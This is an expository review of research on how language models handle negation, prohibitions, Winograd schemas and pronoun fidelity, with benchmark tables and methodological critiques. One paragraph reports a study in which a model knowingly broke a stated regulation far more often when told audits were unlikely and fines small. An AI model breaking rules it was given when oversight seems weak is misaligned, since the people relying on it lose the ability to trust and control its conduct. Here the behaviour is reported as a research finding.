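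In the last column, supervised fine-tuning scores slightly better than ALiT, but its diversity fell to 8% on PopQA, so a single answer made up about 92% of the replies in a typical category. Always answering "Paris" is correct when the question asks what is not a country's capital, unless the country is France. When the original answer was also the model's default answer, fine-tuning lowered the change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. When the two answers differed, fine-tuning reached 94.8% and ALiT only 67.1%. Yoon and colleagues must have weighted or selected the questions differently for this comparison, because both of ALiT's figures are well below its overall rates.

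ALiT left accuracy on plain questions unchanged and lowered the average score on four tests of general ability only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%, compared with 77.0% after supervised fine-tuning. But Yoon and colleagues trained only one model, from the family in which their account of the negation signal works best.

ALiT also has the faults of the correction it strengthens. If negation moves a model towards "Paris" in a question about France, increasing β may never make another city the top answer. ALiT then resets β to 1, which trains the model to repeat its original answer.

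## Instructions that forbid an action

People routinely tell language models what not to do. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts that programmers had written into their code, found at least one negative instruction, such as "Don't translate the text to English", in about 31% of them. A model that overlooks the negation may do what the instruction forbids.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarises *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) as showing that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Both figures are in the original paper, but they are weaker evidence than this summary suggests.

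### Should he rob the store?

Elkins and Chun wrote 14 dilemmas from medicine, finance, business, law, the military, education and science. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Each prompt paired a dilemma with one of four proposals, and the model had to answer "agree" or "disagree" before giving its reasons. The 16 models were eight American commercial models, four Chinese models and four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 30 times.

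The researchers then converted the answers into approval of the act. Agreeing that he should rob the store counts as approval, and so does disagreeing that he should not. The table uses the robbery as its example, but the approval rates (in percent) cover all 14 dilemmas:

| Proposal | Counts as approval | Small open models | US models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store. | Agree | 24 | 25 | 37 |
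| He should not rob the store. | Disagree | 77 | 34 | 21 |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store. | Agree | 31 | 32 | 39 |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. | Disagree | 100 | 57 | 44 |

The small models disagreed with 76% of the "should" proposals and 77% of the "should not" proposals. Disagreeing with a "should not" proposal counts as approving the action, so their approval rate rose from 24% to 77% even though they gave nearly the same answers to opposite sentences. A program that always answered "disagree" would get approval rates of 0%, 100%, 0% and 100% in the four rows. The models may have overlooked the "not", or they may tend to disagree with any proposal. Either would be a serious fault in an adviser, but not a preference for forbidden acts.

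A person can disagree with a prohibition without approving of the action it forbids. Someone who disagrees with "She should not take the job" may think only that she is free to take it.

The compound sentence is even harder to interpret. In "He should not rob the store", the "not" applies to the robbery. In the last row of the table, the "not" applies to saving the daughter, and the robbery appears only as a condition. A person could reject that sentence because it sounds callous, without approving of theft. Elkins and Chun warn against attributing the 100% to negation alone.

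They also had two trained annotators read 198 of the responses, including the reasons. Of the 102 that the conversion had counted as approval, 39 did not support the act, including 25 whose reasons opposed it. When the annotators' readings were weighted to represent all the responses, support for the act was 34% for the plain "should" proposals, 26% for "should not" and 42% for the compound prohibition. By this measure, adding "not" made models slightly less supportive of the act. The problem remains for software that reads only the "agree" or "disagree". The small models' reasons also contradicted their decisions in 32% of the responses the annotators checked.

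The commercial models were more consistent on average, but some of their individual results were strange. In the robbery dilemma, the US models' approval of the robbery rose from 40% to 98% when the proposal contained "not", and was 0% for the compound prohibition. If their answers are taken literally, the models almost always rejected "He should not rob the store" but always agreed that he should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. Ignoring "not" can't explain these answers, and they make little sense as a moral view.

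### A threshold for unsupervised use

To compare models, Elkins and Chun defined a Negation Sensitivity Index, the gap between a model's highest and lowest approval rates across the four proposals:

$$\mathrm{NSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f$$

Here P_f is the approval rate for proposal f. A score of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 means the model went from never approving to always approving depending on the wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, worse than one of the small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.37, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the best scores, at 0.18. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it.

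Elkins and Chun suggest letting a model give moral judgements unsupervised if it scores below 0.20. From 0.20 to 0.49, people would review its judgements in high-risk areas, and from 0.50 a person would have to confirm every one. For finance, business and the military, the limits drop to 0.10 and 0.35. They stress that nobody has validated these limits. The problems with the conversion also affect the index. A low score shows only that a model is consistent, so one that always recommended the robbery would score a perfect 0.

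*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit, told 23 models to think through the ethics before deciding. Some still had approval rates of 80% to 97% for acts that, according to the proposal, should not be done. The audit used the same conversion, so a tendency to disagree would inflate these figures too.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Yes-or-no questions can be just as ambiguous. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For instance, given "Savir must be at the party", the right answer to "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" is "No".

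To isolate the effect of the form of negation, the researchers asked the same questions with "not correct" in place of "incorrect", and "not valid" in place of "invalid". The premise, the conclusion and the right answer all stayed the same. Each model answered 2,400 questions of each kind. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
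|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 77.6 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| All 29 models | 52.3 | 33.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.5% on the "not" questions, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it must have consistently interpreted them in an unintended way. This is probably because "Is it not correct that ...?" often invites agreement in English, as "Is it not a lovely day?" does, and a person may answer "Yes" to mean that the statement is correct. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Their comparison changes only the wording, but that can also change what the question seems to ask.

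This can't be the whole explanation, because "Is it not probable that ...?" can also invite agreement, yet the models scored 56.5% on it and only 29.2% on "Does it not follow that ...?" Their score on "Is it incorrect that ...?" was also about 56%. The researchers did not test people, so we don't know how many of these answers a human reader would share. They also turned reasoning off or down where they could and scored only the first word of each answer.

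Many of the models favoured one answer. For each model, Hasan and colleagues took the lower of two scores, one on questions whose right answer was "Yes" and one on questions whose right answer was "No". Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 50%. Negated questions are best avoided where possible, since the models averaged 68% to 71% on the affirmative versions.

### Telling a model not to use a word

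Elkins and Chun asked for opinions on what somebody else should do, and they note that their results don't show whether models obey prohibitions. A simple way to test obedience is to forbid a word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word completion, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. The model's probability of giving the word without the instruction, P₀, predicted how often it would disobey:

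$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76 P_0)}}$$

This gives 5% when P₀ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. The test is harsh because the model also had to answer in exactly one word. Without "Paris", there is no good one-word answer to the question about France, so the model had to either disobey or give a false or odd answer.

Naming a forbidden word can also make a model more likely to use it, just as trying not to think of a white bear can make people think of one. Rana found some evidence of this. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model disobeyed and 13% of those where it obeyed. But in most failures the instruction lowered the probability, just not by enough, similar to the weak corrections that Yoon and colleagues found for factual questions.

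Models follow such instructions more often when they have good alternatives. In the game Taboo, a player describes a word without using five related words listed on a card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 Italian cards. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, 34% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules. When it listed the words and told the model to avoid them, 91% did. For gpt-oss-20b, the figure was 72% without reasoning and 97% with it. Software that blocked the forbidden words as the model wrote raised Gemma's score to 98.5% but lowered the score of gpt-oss-20b with reasoning to 92%, partly because it more often revealed the word it was describing.

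A model can also understand a rule and still break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier under a regulation that required environmental certification. Ten of them always complied when the rule was a plain command. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when it was also told that audits were unlikely and the fine was small. Across all the experiments, the models mentioned the rule in 96% of the cases where they broke it, so better handling of negation would not have helped.

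### Saying what to do instead

*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) gives the common advice to state the desired result and keep "do not" for hard limits, such as a ban on exposing private data. It suggests replacing "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullet points of under twenty words each. The replacement probably works better, but it also gives the model much more information, so an improvement wouldn't show that the word "not" was the problem.

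*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested instructions meant to stop a persona from influencing unrelated answers in two models that were playing one. An instruction that specified where the persona applied and what to do elsewhere worked more often than a prohibition alone.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, made a fairer comparison by expressing one requirement in several ways. They gave models 100 short tasks and asked for an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, so this remedy has been tried on models from 2026. Across eleven models, the share of answers with the right length was:

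| Instruction (N is the number of words) | Right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The positive instruction scored about ten points higher than "do not use more or fewer", but "do not fail" did just as well. The three best instructions all contain "exactly N words", two of them inside a double negative. Stating the target plainly may therefore matter more than avoiding negation.

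A second experiment with nine models supports this. The short positive instruction produced the right length in 54.9% of answers, and the worst "avoid" instruction in 33.8%. But "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which contains no negation, produced it in only 36.7%. Rewording a prohibition as a positive instruction can help a good deal, but a wordy version may lose most of the benefit.

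### Warning the model about negation

Another option is to keep the negation and add a warning. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, had models label about 90,000 sentences as true or false, and added one of four prompts to the question:

- Pay attention to any negation and distractors (sentences that don't make sense).
- Pay attention to any negation (words like "not", "no", "never", etc.).
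- You are a linguistic expert who understands the effect of negation words.
- You are an expert in analysing negations in sentences.

The first prompt produced the largest gain in overall accuracy, raising IBM's Granite 3.0 with 2 billion parameters by 3.17 points, from 57.8% to 60.9%. It also raised Qwen2.5-14B from 66.9% to 68.6%, but the other three prompts lowered that model's score, and all four lowered the score of Qwen1.5-1.8B. Swapping the order of the first warning and the question changed Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy by 2.2 points, so gains of this size may depend on details of the prompt unrelated to negation.

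Barreto and Jana also report a 25-point gain on sentences made false by an out-of-place word, such as one that calls a "use" a kind of document. But this gain took Granite only from 7% to 32%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. They tested only small or older models, including GPT-2, and none from 2026.

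## Winograd schemas and pronouns in ordinary text

To understand a pronoun, like "not", a reader has to connect it with other words in the text. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether programs can do this with pronouns. In its best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about how objects fit into containers.

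A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains a sentence of this kind about a city council and demonstrators.

### An alternative to the Turing test

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 to replace the Turing test, which a program passes if a judge can't tell it from a person in conversation. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, write that contests based on the Turing test had produced winners that were plainly not intelligent. Levesque wanted a test that was easy to score and hard to cheat on.

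His rules exclude sentences with easy clues. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" breaks the rules because pills can't be pregnant. So does a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test also uses only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a shortcut such as choosing the nearest noun has a 50% chance of being right.

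Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour. The version that most researchers use has 273 sentences. For several years, programs did badly on such problems. Six programs entered a competition in 2016, and the best got 58% right. In 2018, a rule-based program scored 57% on the 273 sentences.

Language models then improved quickly. A BERT model with extra training on pronoun problems reached 72.5% in May 2019, and a RoBERTa model reached 90.1% in November. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without training on schemas. In most studies, people get 92% to 96% of such sentences right.

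Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, conclude that these models beat the test without acquiring the common sense its creators had hoped to measure. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email to Davis. He expected engineers to find clever tricks for this narrow kind of sentence.

One such trick is word association. In one of the 273 sentences, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. An earlier study found 37 sentences with this flaw, but they can't explain a score of 90%, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average only 57%. Tests that require reasons better support the sceptics, because models that chose the right antecedent often failed to pick the correct explanation for it. Those tests date from 2020 and 2021, and newer models may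 do better.

### WinoGrande and adversarial filtering

The RoBERTa model that scored 90.1% had been trained on WinoGrande, a much larger collection by Sakaguchi and colleagues. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences for it, including the one about Robert and Samuel getting ready for school. Each sentence has a blank in place of the pronoun, and the model must choose which of two names or nouns fills it.

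Large collections often contain patterns that give away the answer. People are more likely to describe an advanced rock climber as strong than as weak, for example. Sakaguchi and colleagues used adversarial filtering to remove such items, which means that they used a model to find the items that were too easy:

1. RoBERTa turns every item into a vector.
2. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a different random part of the data, guess the answers from the vectors alone.
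3. The program discards the easiest items, provided that more than 75% of the classifiers got them right.
4. The process starts again with the remaining items.

This left 12,282 items. Sakaguchi and colleagues' model answered 79.1% of the test items correctly, compared with 94% for people. By 2021, a version of T5, another language model, had reached about 91%.

The filter also often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the remaining items have no twin. Without the twin, a model that relies on a shortcut may never be given the sentence where the shortcut fails. Some items are also faulty. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the model has to say which of the two were square.

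### Moving the blank to the end

If a model understands a sentence, it should also cope with a paraphrase. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tested this with the 1,267 items in WinoGrande's validation set, a portion with public answers. They rewrote the items so that the blank comes last. An invented example would be:

- Original: The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large.
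- Paraphrase: The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too large is the ___.

Five language models generated the paraphrases. The researchers chose the best one for each item, corrected 433 by hand and dropped 82 items that were already faulty. They then tested ten models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families. All ten scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on the paraphrases.

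To see whether the models had memorised the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues also paraphrased 100 sentences from the Winograd Schema Challenge, many of which appear on the internet. These are some of the results, in percent, where guessing would give 50:

| Model | WinoGrande, original | WinoGrande, paraphrase | Winograd sample, original | Winograd sample, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
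| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 69 | 58 | 86 | 54 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74 | 68 | 86 | 58 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 66 | 54 | 82 | 56 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 69 | 58 | 82 | 58 |

Scores on the Winograd sample fell by 18 to 32 points across all ten models. Memorisation probably explains some of the drop, since one large collection of training text contains 58% of the Winograd sentences.

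Exposure to the validation items during training explains much less of the drop on WinoGrande. The researchers searched the training data of two older model families, Llama 1 and Pythia, for these items. They found 22 in Llama 1's data and none in Pythia's, yet both families did worse on the paraphrases. The largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%. The Llama 1 models did not do significantly better on the 22 items than on the others, though the sample is too small to reveal a small advantage.

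The scoring method is a bigger problem, because it changed along with the wording. For an original sentence, the researchers put each noun in the blank and compared how probable the model found the words after it:

$$\log p(\text{is too large} \mid \ldots\text{the trophy}) \quad \text{against} \quad \log p(\text{is too large} \mid \ldots\text{the suitcase})$$

In a paraphrase nothing comes after the blank, so they compared the nouns themselves:

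$$\log p(\text{trophy} \mid \ldots\text{is the}) \quad \text{against} \quad \log p(\text{suitcase} \mid \ldots\text{is the})$$

The second comparison favours common words, and also short ones, because a noun that the model splits into several tokens usually gets a lower total. Neither effect has anything to do with understanding the sentence. Gevers and colleagues believe that the new method measures understanding better than the old one, but they acknowledge that the change of method could explain the drop. Asking the models both versions as ordinary questions would show how much of the drop comes from the wording. Their score of 66% for the largest Gemma 2 model on the original items is also odd, because Google had reported 83.7%.

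### Pronouns in news, exams and Wikipedia

Schemas are artificial sentences that people wrote to be difficult for programs. One would therefore expect a system that does well on them to do well on ordinary pronouns too. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, call this the challenge set assumption. If U is a system's score, C a set of difficult examples and D a collection of ordinary ones, the assumption is that for any two systems θ and φ

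$$U(\theta, C) > U(\phi, C) \implies U(\theta, D) > U(\phi, D)$$

In other words, the system that wins on the difficult examples should also win on the ordinary ones.

The researchers tested this on 11 datasets. Five consist of Winograd schemas or similar problems, and the other six contain pronouns from existing texts, such as news and conversations (OntoNotes), English exams (PreCo) and Wikipedia (GAP). To make the scores comparable, they turned the ordinary pronouns into choices between two candidates, like those in the schemas. One candidate is the antecedent, and the other refers to something else. For most of these datasets, both candidates come from the sentence with the pronoun and the two sentences before it. In the comparison below, both systems could read the whole document.

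Some of the resulting questions are very easy for a person. Porada gives an example from ARRAU, a corpus of news and conversations: "If you want to wear make-up, use it sparingly". The candidates for "it" are "make-up" and "you".

The language model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and instruction training, and its prompt included 32 solved examples. Its rival was Maverick, a specialised coreference system that consists of an encoder trained on OntoNotes. The last column shows a combination of the two, the ensemble. All scores are in percent, and the table leaves out one set of only 80 problems:

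| Dataset | Type | Maverick | Llama 3.1 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Ordinary text | 96 | 87 | 93 |
| OntoGUM | Ordinary text | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| PreCo | Ordinary text | 94 | 88 | 95 |
| ARRAU | Ordinary text | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| GAP | Ordinary text | 88 | 77 | 91 |
| KnowRef | Altered forum posts | 87 | 73 | 77 |
| DPR | Schema-like | 78 | 82 | 85 |
| SuperGLUE WSC | Schema-like | 73 | 77 | 79 |
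| Winograd, 273 sentences | Schemas | 71 | 82 | 84 |
| WinoGrande, people only | Schema-like | 60 | 80 | 81 |

Llama won on four of the five challenge sets and lost on all five collections of ordinary text. The other challenge set, KnowRef, consists of real forum posts that a program altered, so it may resemble ordinary text more closely.

Maverick scored 96% on OntoNotes, but the comparison is unfair because Maverick trained on that corpus. When Porada and Cheung used a version trained on PreCo instead, it scored 71% on OntoNotes, well below Llama. The other four collections of ordinary text are better evidence because Maverick had not trained on any of them. It still led by 3 to 11 points on those.

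Memorised schemas can't be the main reason for the reversal either. Up to 30% of the Winograd sentences may have been in Llama's training data, but Llama's lead was largest on WinoGrande, almost none of which was in that data.

The researchers also considered whether Llama was overlooking gender and number. In ordinary text, a pronoun usually has to match its antecedent in both, whereas schemas are built so that these clues never help. The researchers added statements such as "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male" to the ARRAU prompts. Accuracy went from 86% to 87% with statements about gender, and to 85% with statements about number. When they stated the right answer instead, accuracy rose to 99%, so Llama could use extra information if it was useful enough.

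They suggest another explanation but did not test it. In a schema, the antecedent is the noun that would best replace the pronoun, as in "because the trophy is too large". Choosing it is much like predicting the next word, which is what language models are trained to do. In ordinary text, the best replacement is not always the antecedent.

Both systems are from 2024, and the researchers expected larger language models to do better, so the figures cannot be used to compare current models with specialised systems. They do show that a system can score higher on schemas without scoring higher on ordinary pronouns.

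### Combining the two systems

Maverick and Llama make different mistakes, so Porada and Cheung combined them in an ensemble. If Maverick links the pronoun to more than one other expression, the ensemble uses Maverick's answer. Otherwise it uses Llama's. The idea is that Maverick is better with people and things mentioned often in a text, and Llama with those mentioned only once or twice.

Maverick averages 83% across the ten datasets in the table, Llama 82% and the ensemble 87%. The ensemble improves less on whichever of the two systems is better for each dataset. On eight datasets it matches that system or beats it by at most three points, and only the gain on GAP is statistically significant. On the other two, the ensemble trails Maverick by three points (OntoNotes) and ten points (KnowRef).

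The ensemble is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance what kind of pronoun will come up, but it requires running two systems on every text. In his thesis, Porada presents it less as a practical tool than as a way to show that different systems do better on the two kinds of test.

### Corpora that disagree about coreference

Scores on ordinary text have a problem of their own, which is that the people who build corpora don't agree on what coreference is. Porada compares the rules of several corpora, including these two:

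| Example | OntoNotes | PreCo |
|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" and a later "dogs", both meaning dogs in general | Usually not coreferent | Can be coreferent |
| "Sales will grow" and a later "the growth" | Can be coreferent | Not coreferent |
| "He" and "the teacher" in "He is the teacher" | Not coreferent | Coreferent |

Such differences can cause a correct answer to be scored as an error. A PreCo passage about melting permafrost mentions trees in general twice, and its annotators linked the two mentions. A system trained on OntoNotes left them unlinked, as the OntoNotes rules require, and was marked wrong. Across seven corpora, Porada found that a system's apparent failure on new text often reflected a change in the annotation rules.

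This is unlikely to explain why Llama did worse than Maverick. Those questions were only about pronouns, and each had one marked antecedent and one wrong candidate. Under any sensible definition of coreference, "it" refers to "make-up", not "you".

Porada also uses convergent validity, the idea from the social sciences that two tests of the same ability should rank systems in roughly the same order. Llama and Maverick rank in the opposite order on schemas and ordinary text, so at least one kind of test must measure something besides a general ability to resolve pronouns.

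Rankings on a single corpus can mislead too. When Porada and a colleague compared five coreference systems built on the same language model, most of the progress reported over the previous five years disappeared. Newer systems had done better largely because they used better language models rather than better methods for coreference.

### Reading experiments with language models

Accuracy shows only whether a system found the antecedent. Psychologists also measure how long people take to read an anaphor, since a longer time suggests that the antecedent was harder to retrieve from memory. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) repeated three classic reading experiments with five open models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and two Mistral models (7B and 24B).

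In place of reading time they used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a token is:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 p$$

Here p is the probability the model gave the token before seeing it. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3. Earlier studies had found that people tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly.

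One of the texts is about a mechanic who kicks a metal chair in frustration and drives home to fetch a tool. Later "he felt foolish for having kicked the metal furniture". The anaphor "the metal furniture" refers back to its antecedent, the chair. People read the anaphor more slowly if the drive took two hours than if it took ten minutes, even though about the same number of sentences separate it from the antecedent.

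Each text has four versions, which combine two factors. The researchers averaged the surprisal over the tokens of the anaphor and rescaled the four results so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Surprisals of 4, 5, 6 and 8, for example, would become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They then averaged the rescaled values over all the texts. A model matched the human pattern if its surprisal was lowest in the version that should be easiest and highest in the one that should be hardest.

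| What varied | Texts | Models that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the title drew attention to the antecedent, and whether it was about 6 or 15 sentences back | 16 | 4 of 5 |
| How far the character travelled, and how much time passed in the story | 19 | 2 of 5 |
| How typical the antecedent was of its category, and how typical a second object was | 19 | 0 of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues ran no statistical tests because they had so few texts. A rough check is to assume that the four versions come out in random order, in which case a model would fit the pattern one time in twelve. Four fits out of five are therefore hard to attribute to chance, while two are much weaker evidence. This check overstates the evidence, because all the models were given the same texts and may have responded to the same quirks in them. The rescaling also gives a text with tiny differences between its versions as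 much weight as one with large differences.

A model could show the effects of title and distance without much understanding. Language models generally give more weight to recent words, and a title that draws attention to the chair may just be another mention of it. The word "metal" also appears in both the antecedent and the anaphor, so repetition could explain part of the drop in surprisal.

The last experiment tested interference. When the mechanic also walks past a wooden desk, people take longer to work out which piece of furniture he kicked, because a desk is typical furniture too. A less typical object, such as a wooden shelf, slows them down less. None of the models showed the full pattern, and only GPT-2 XL, the oldest and smallest of them, got even the easiest and hardest versions in the right order.

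The answers to the comprehension questions give little support to the idea that a model isn't confused by the desk because it has a better memory than a person. Llama 3.1 was the only model whose accuracy followed the human pattern in this experiment, and it got few of the answers right. A second piece of furniture is also a milder form of interference than a second person who has their own pronoun.

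## Keeping each person's pronoun when two people are mentioned

A reader solves a Winograd schema by working out which person a pronoun refers to, whereas a writer starts with the person and has to use the right pronoun. A writer who has called an accountant "she" must keep doing so, even after a few sentences about somebody else. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) call this skill pronoun fidelity in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. In their test, RUFF, adding one sentence about a second person lowered language models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, while people almost never made a mistake.

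### The accountant and the taxpayer

Each item in RUFF has an introduction, up to five distractor sentences about another person, and a task sentence with a blank:

| Part | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full. |
| First distractor | The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early. |
| Second distractor | Their sleep had been fitful. |
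| Task | The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns. |

The answer is "her", since only the accountant would charge for preparing tax returns.

A program assembles these items from templates. Each of the 60 occupations has one task sentence for each of three grammatical forms ("she", "her" as an object and "her" as a possessive). Each task sentence can follow any of ten introductions, and the accountant can be "he", "she", "they" or "xe", a neopronoun (a recently coined pronoun that doesn't mark gender). This gives 60 × 3 × 10 × 4 = 7,200 items without distractors. The taxpayer always gets a different pronoun from the accountant. With up to five distractors, the total exceeds five million items. The distractors are about everyday things like sleep and hunger, so they suit any occupation and give no false information about the accountant.

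Two people, one of them an author of the paper, filled in the blank for 600 items. Each made one error, for a score of 99.8%.

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 models with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. For 29 of them, they filled the blank with each of the four pronouns and took the version that the model found most probable as its answer. For decoders, the models that generate text from left to right, the score of a text s with T tokens is

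$$\log P(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

In one example, a decoder gave the text a score of −102.96 with "her", −103.41 with "their", −105.35 with "his" and −123.28 with "xyr", the possessive of "xe". "Her" had the highest score, so it was the model's answer, although it was only about 1.6 times as probable as "their". For encoders, the researchers hid one token at a time, had the model predict it from all the others, and added up the scores. They prompted the remaining eight models with ordinary questions.

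### What one more sentence does

Without an introduction, every model tended to choose "he". When the introduction came directly before the task sentence, all of them scored above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best, the encoder MosaicBERT, reached 95%. Accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she", and lowest for "they" and "xe". Some of the smallest decoders almost never chose "xe", but Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters got 96% of the "xe" items right, a higher share than for "they".

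Encoders did better than decoders of the same size. Without distractors, which are sentences about a second person, RoBERTa-base scored 86%, a decoder with the same number of parameters scored 55%, and one over 500 times larger scored 83%. Distractors widened the gap. Decoders got worse with each one added, while encoders did worst after one and then partly recovered. With five distractors, MosaicBERT was right 87% of the time and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters 37%.

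Gautam and colleagues suggest that encoders do better because they can use the words on both sides of the blank to connect the two mentions of the accountant, while training to predict the next word may teach decoders to rely on recent words. The scoring may also favour encoders. A decoder's choice depends only on the blank and the words after it, because the four versions are identical up to that point. An encoder's score also includes how well it predicts the "her" in the introduction from the "her" in the blank, so a matching pronoun can count twice.

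Another reason to doubt that the encoders keep track of people is that the right answer in RUFF is always the first pronoun in the text. A program that only repeated that pronoun would score 100%. Some task sentences are also easy to solve by association, such as one about whether a janitor or a child has to mop the floor.

To find out why models failed, the researchers compared each wrong answer with the model's choice when it saw only the task sentence. Suppose a model fills the accountant's blank with "his" when it sees only that sentence. If it answers "their" after reading the full item, it has repeated the taxpayer's pronoun, and if it answers "his", it has fallen back on its earlier preference. These two errors accounted for 74% to 93% of the wrong answers that could be classified. Decoders mostly repeated the distractor's pronoun, in up to about 85% of their errors as the number of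 distractors grew, while encoders increasingly fell back on their preference.

These results are from 2024, and the newest models in the test dated from 2023.

### German nouns that give away the answer

*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) provides good evidence that losing track of the introduction is not the main reason models choose the wrong pronoun. It repeats the test in German, where the noun itself often reveals the pronoun. "Die Tierärztin" (a female vet) takes "sie" ("she") and "der Tierarzt" (a male vet) takes "er" ("he"). A model can therefore fill the blank in a sentence about what the vet said without reading any introduction, and the seven models tested did so almost perfectly for both pronouns.

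Their accuracy still fell sharply when distractor sentences about a second person came first. Across items with zero to five distractors, it averaged 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie". The task sentence alone had been enough, so in these cases the extra sentences must have changed the models' answers. With one distractor, 57% to 86% of each model's errors repeated the other person's pronoun. Three people who filled in 600 of the German items got them all right.

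The extra cue seemed to help in one respect. The difference between "er" and "sie" was not statistically significant, whereas English models had done clearly better with "he" than with "she". But the models almost never produced a German neopronoun unless the introduction had used it, and even then the results varied, averaging 66.7% for "xier" and 23.5% for "en".

### Newer models

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, tested ten decoders from 2024 and early 2025, all with instruction training. They left out "xe" and asked multiple-choice questions with three options, so guessing would give 33%. These are some of the results, in percent. The last two columns divide the items about two people by the form of the missing pronoun:

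| Model | One person | Two people | Two people, "he/she/they" | Two people, "him/her/them" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 93.2 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 93.6 | 80.4 | 95.8 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 94.2 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 48.8 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 85.4 | 51.6 | 64.2 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.2 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 90.4 | 48.8 | 67.9 | 31.3 |
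| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.4 | 43.2 | 40.4 | 48.8 |

Across all ten models, average accuracy fell from 79% to 58%. But two of them made no mistakes when the blank was the subject of a verb, so a second person doesn't always confuse a model. Judging by the scores, only 20 of the 500 items about two people needed a possessive pronoun, which is too few to say much about possessives.

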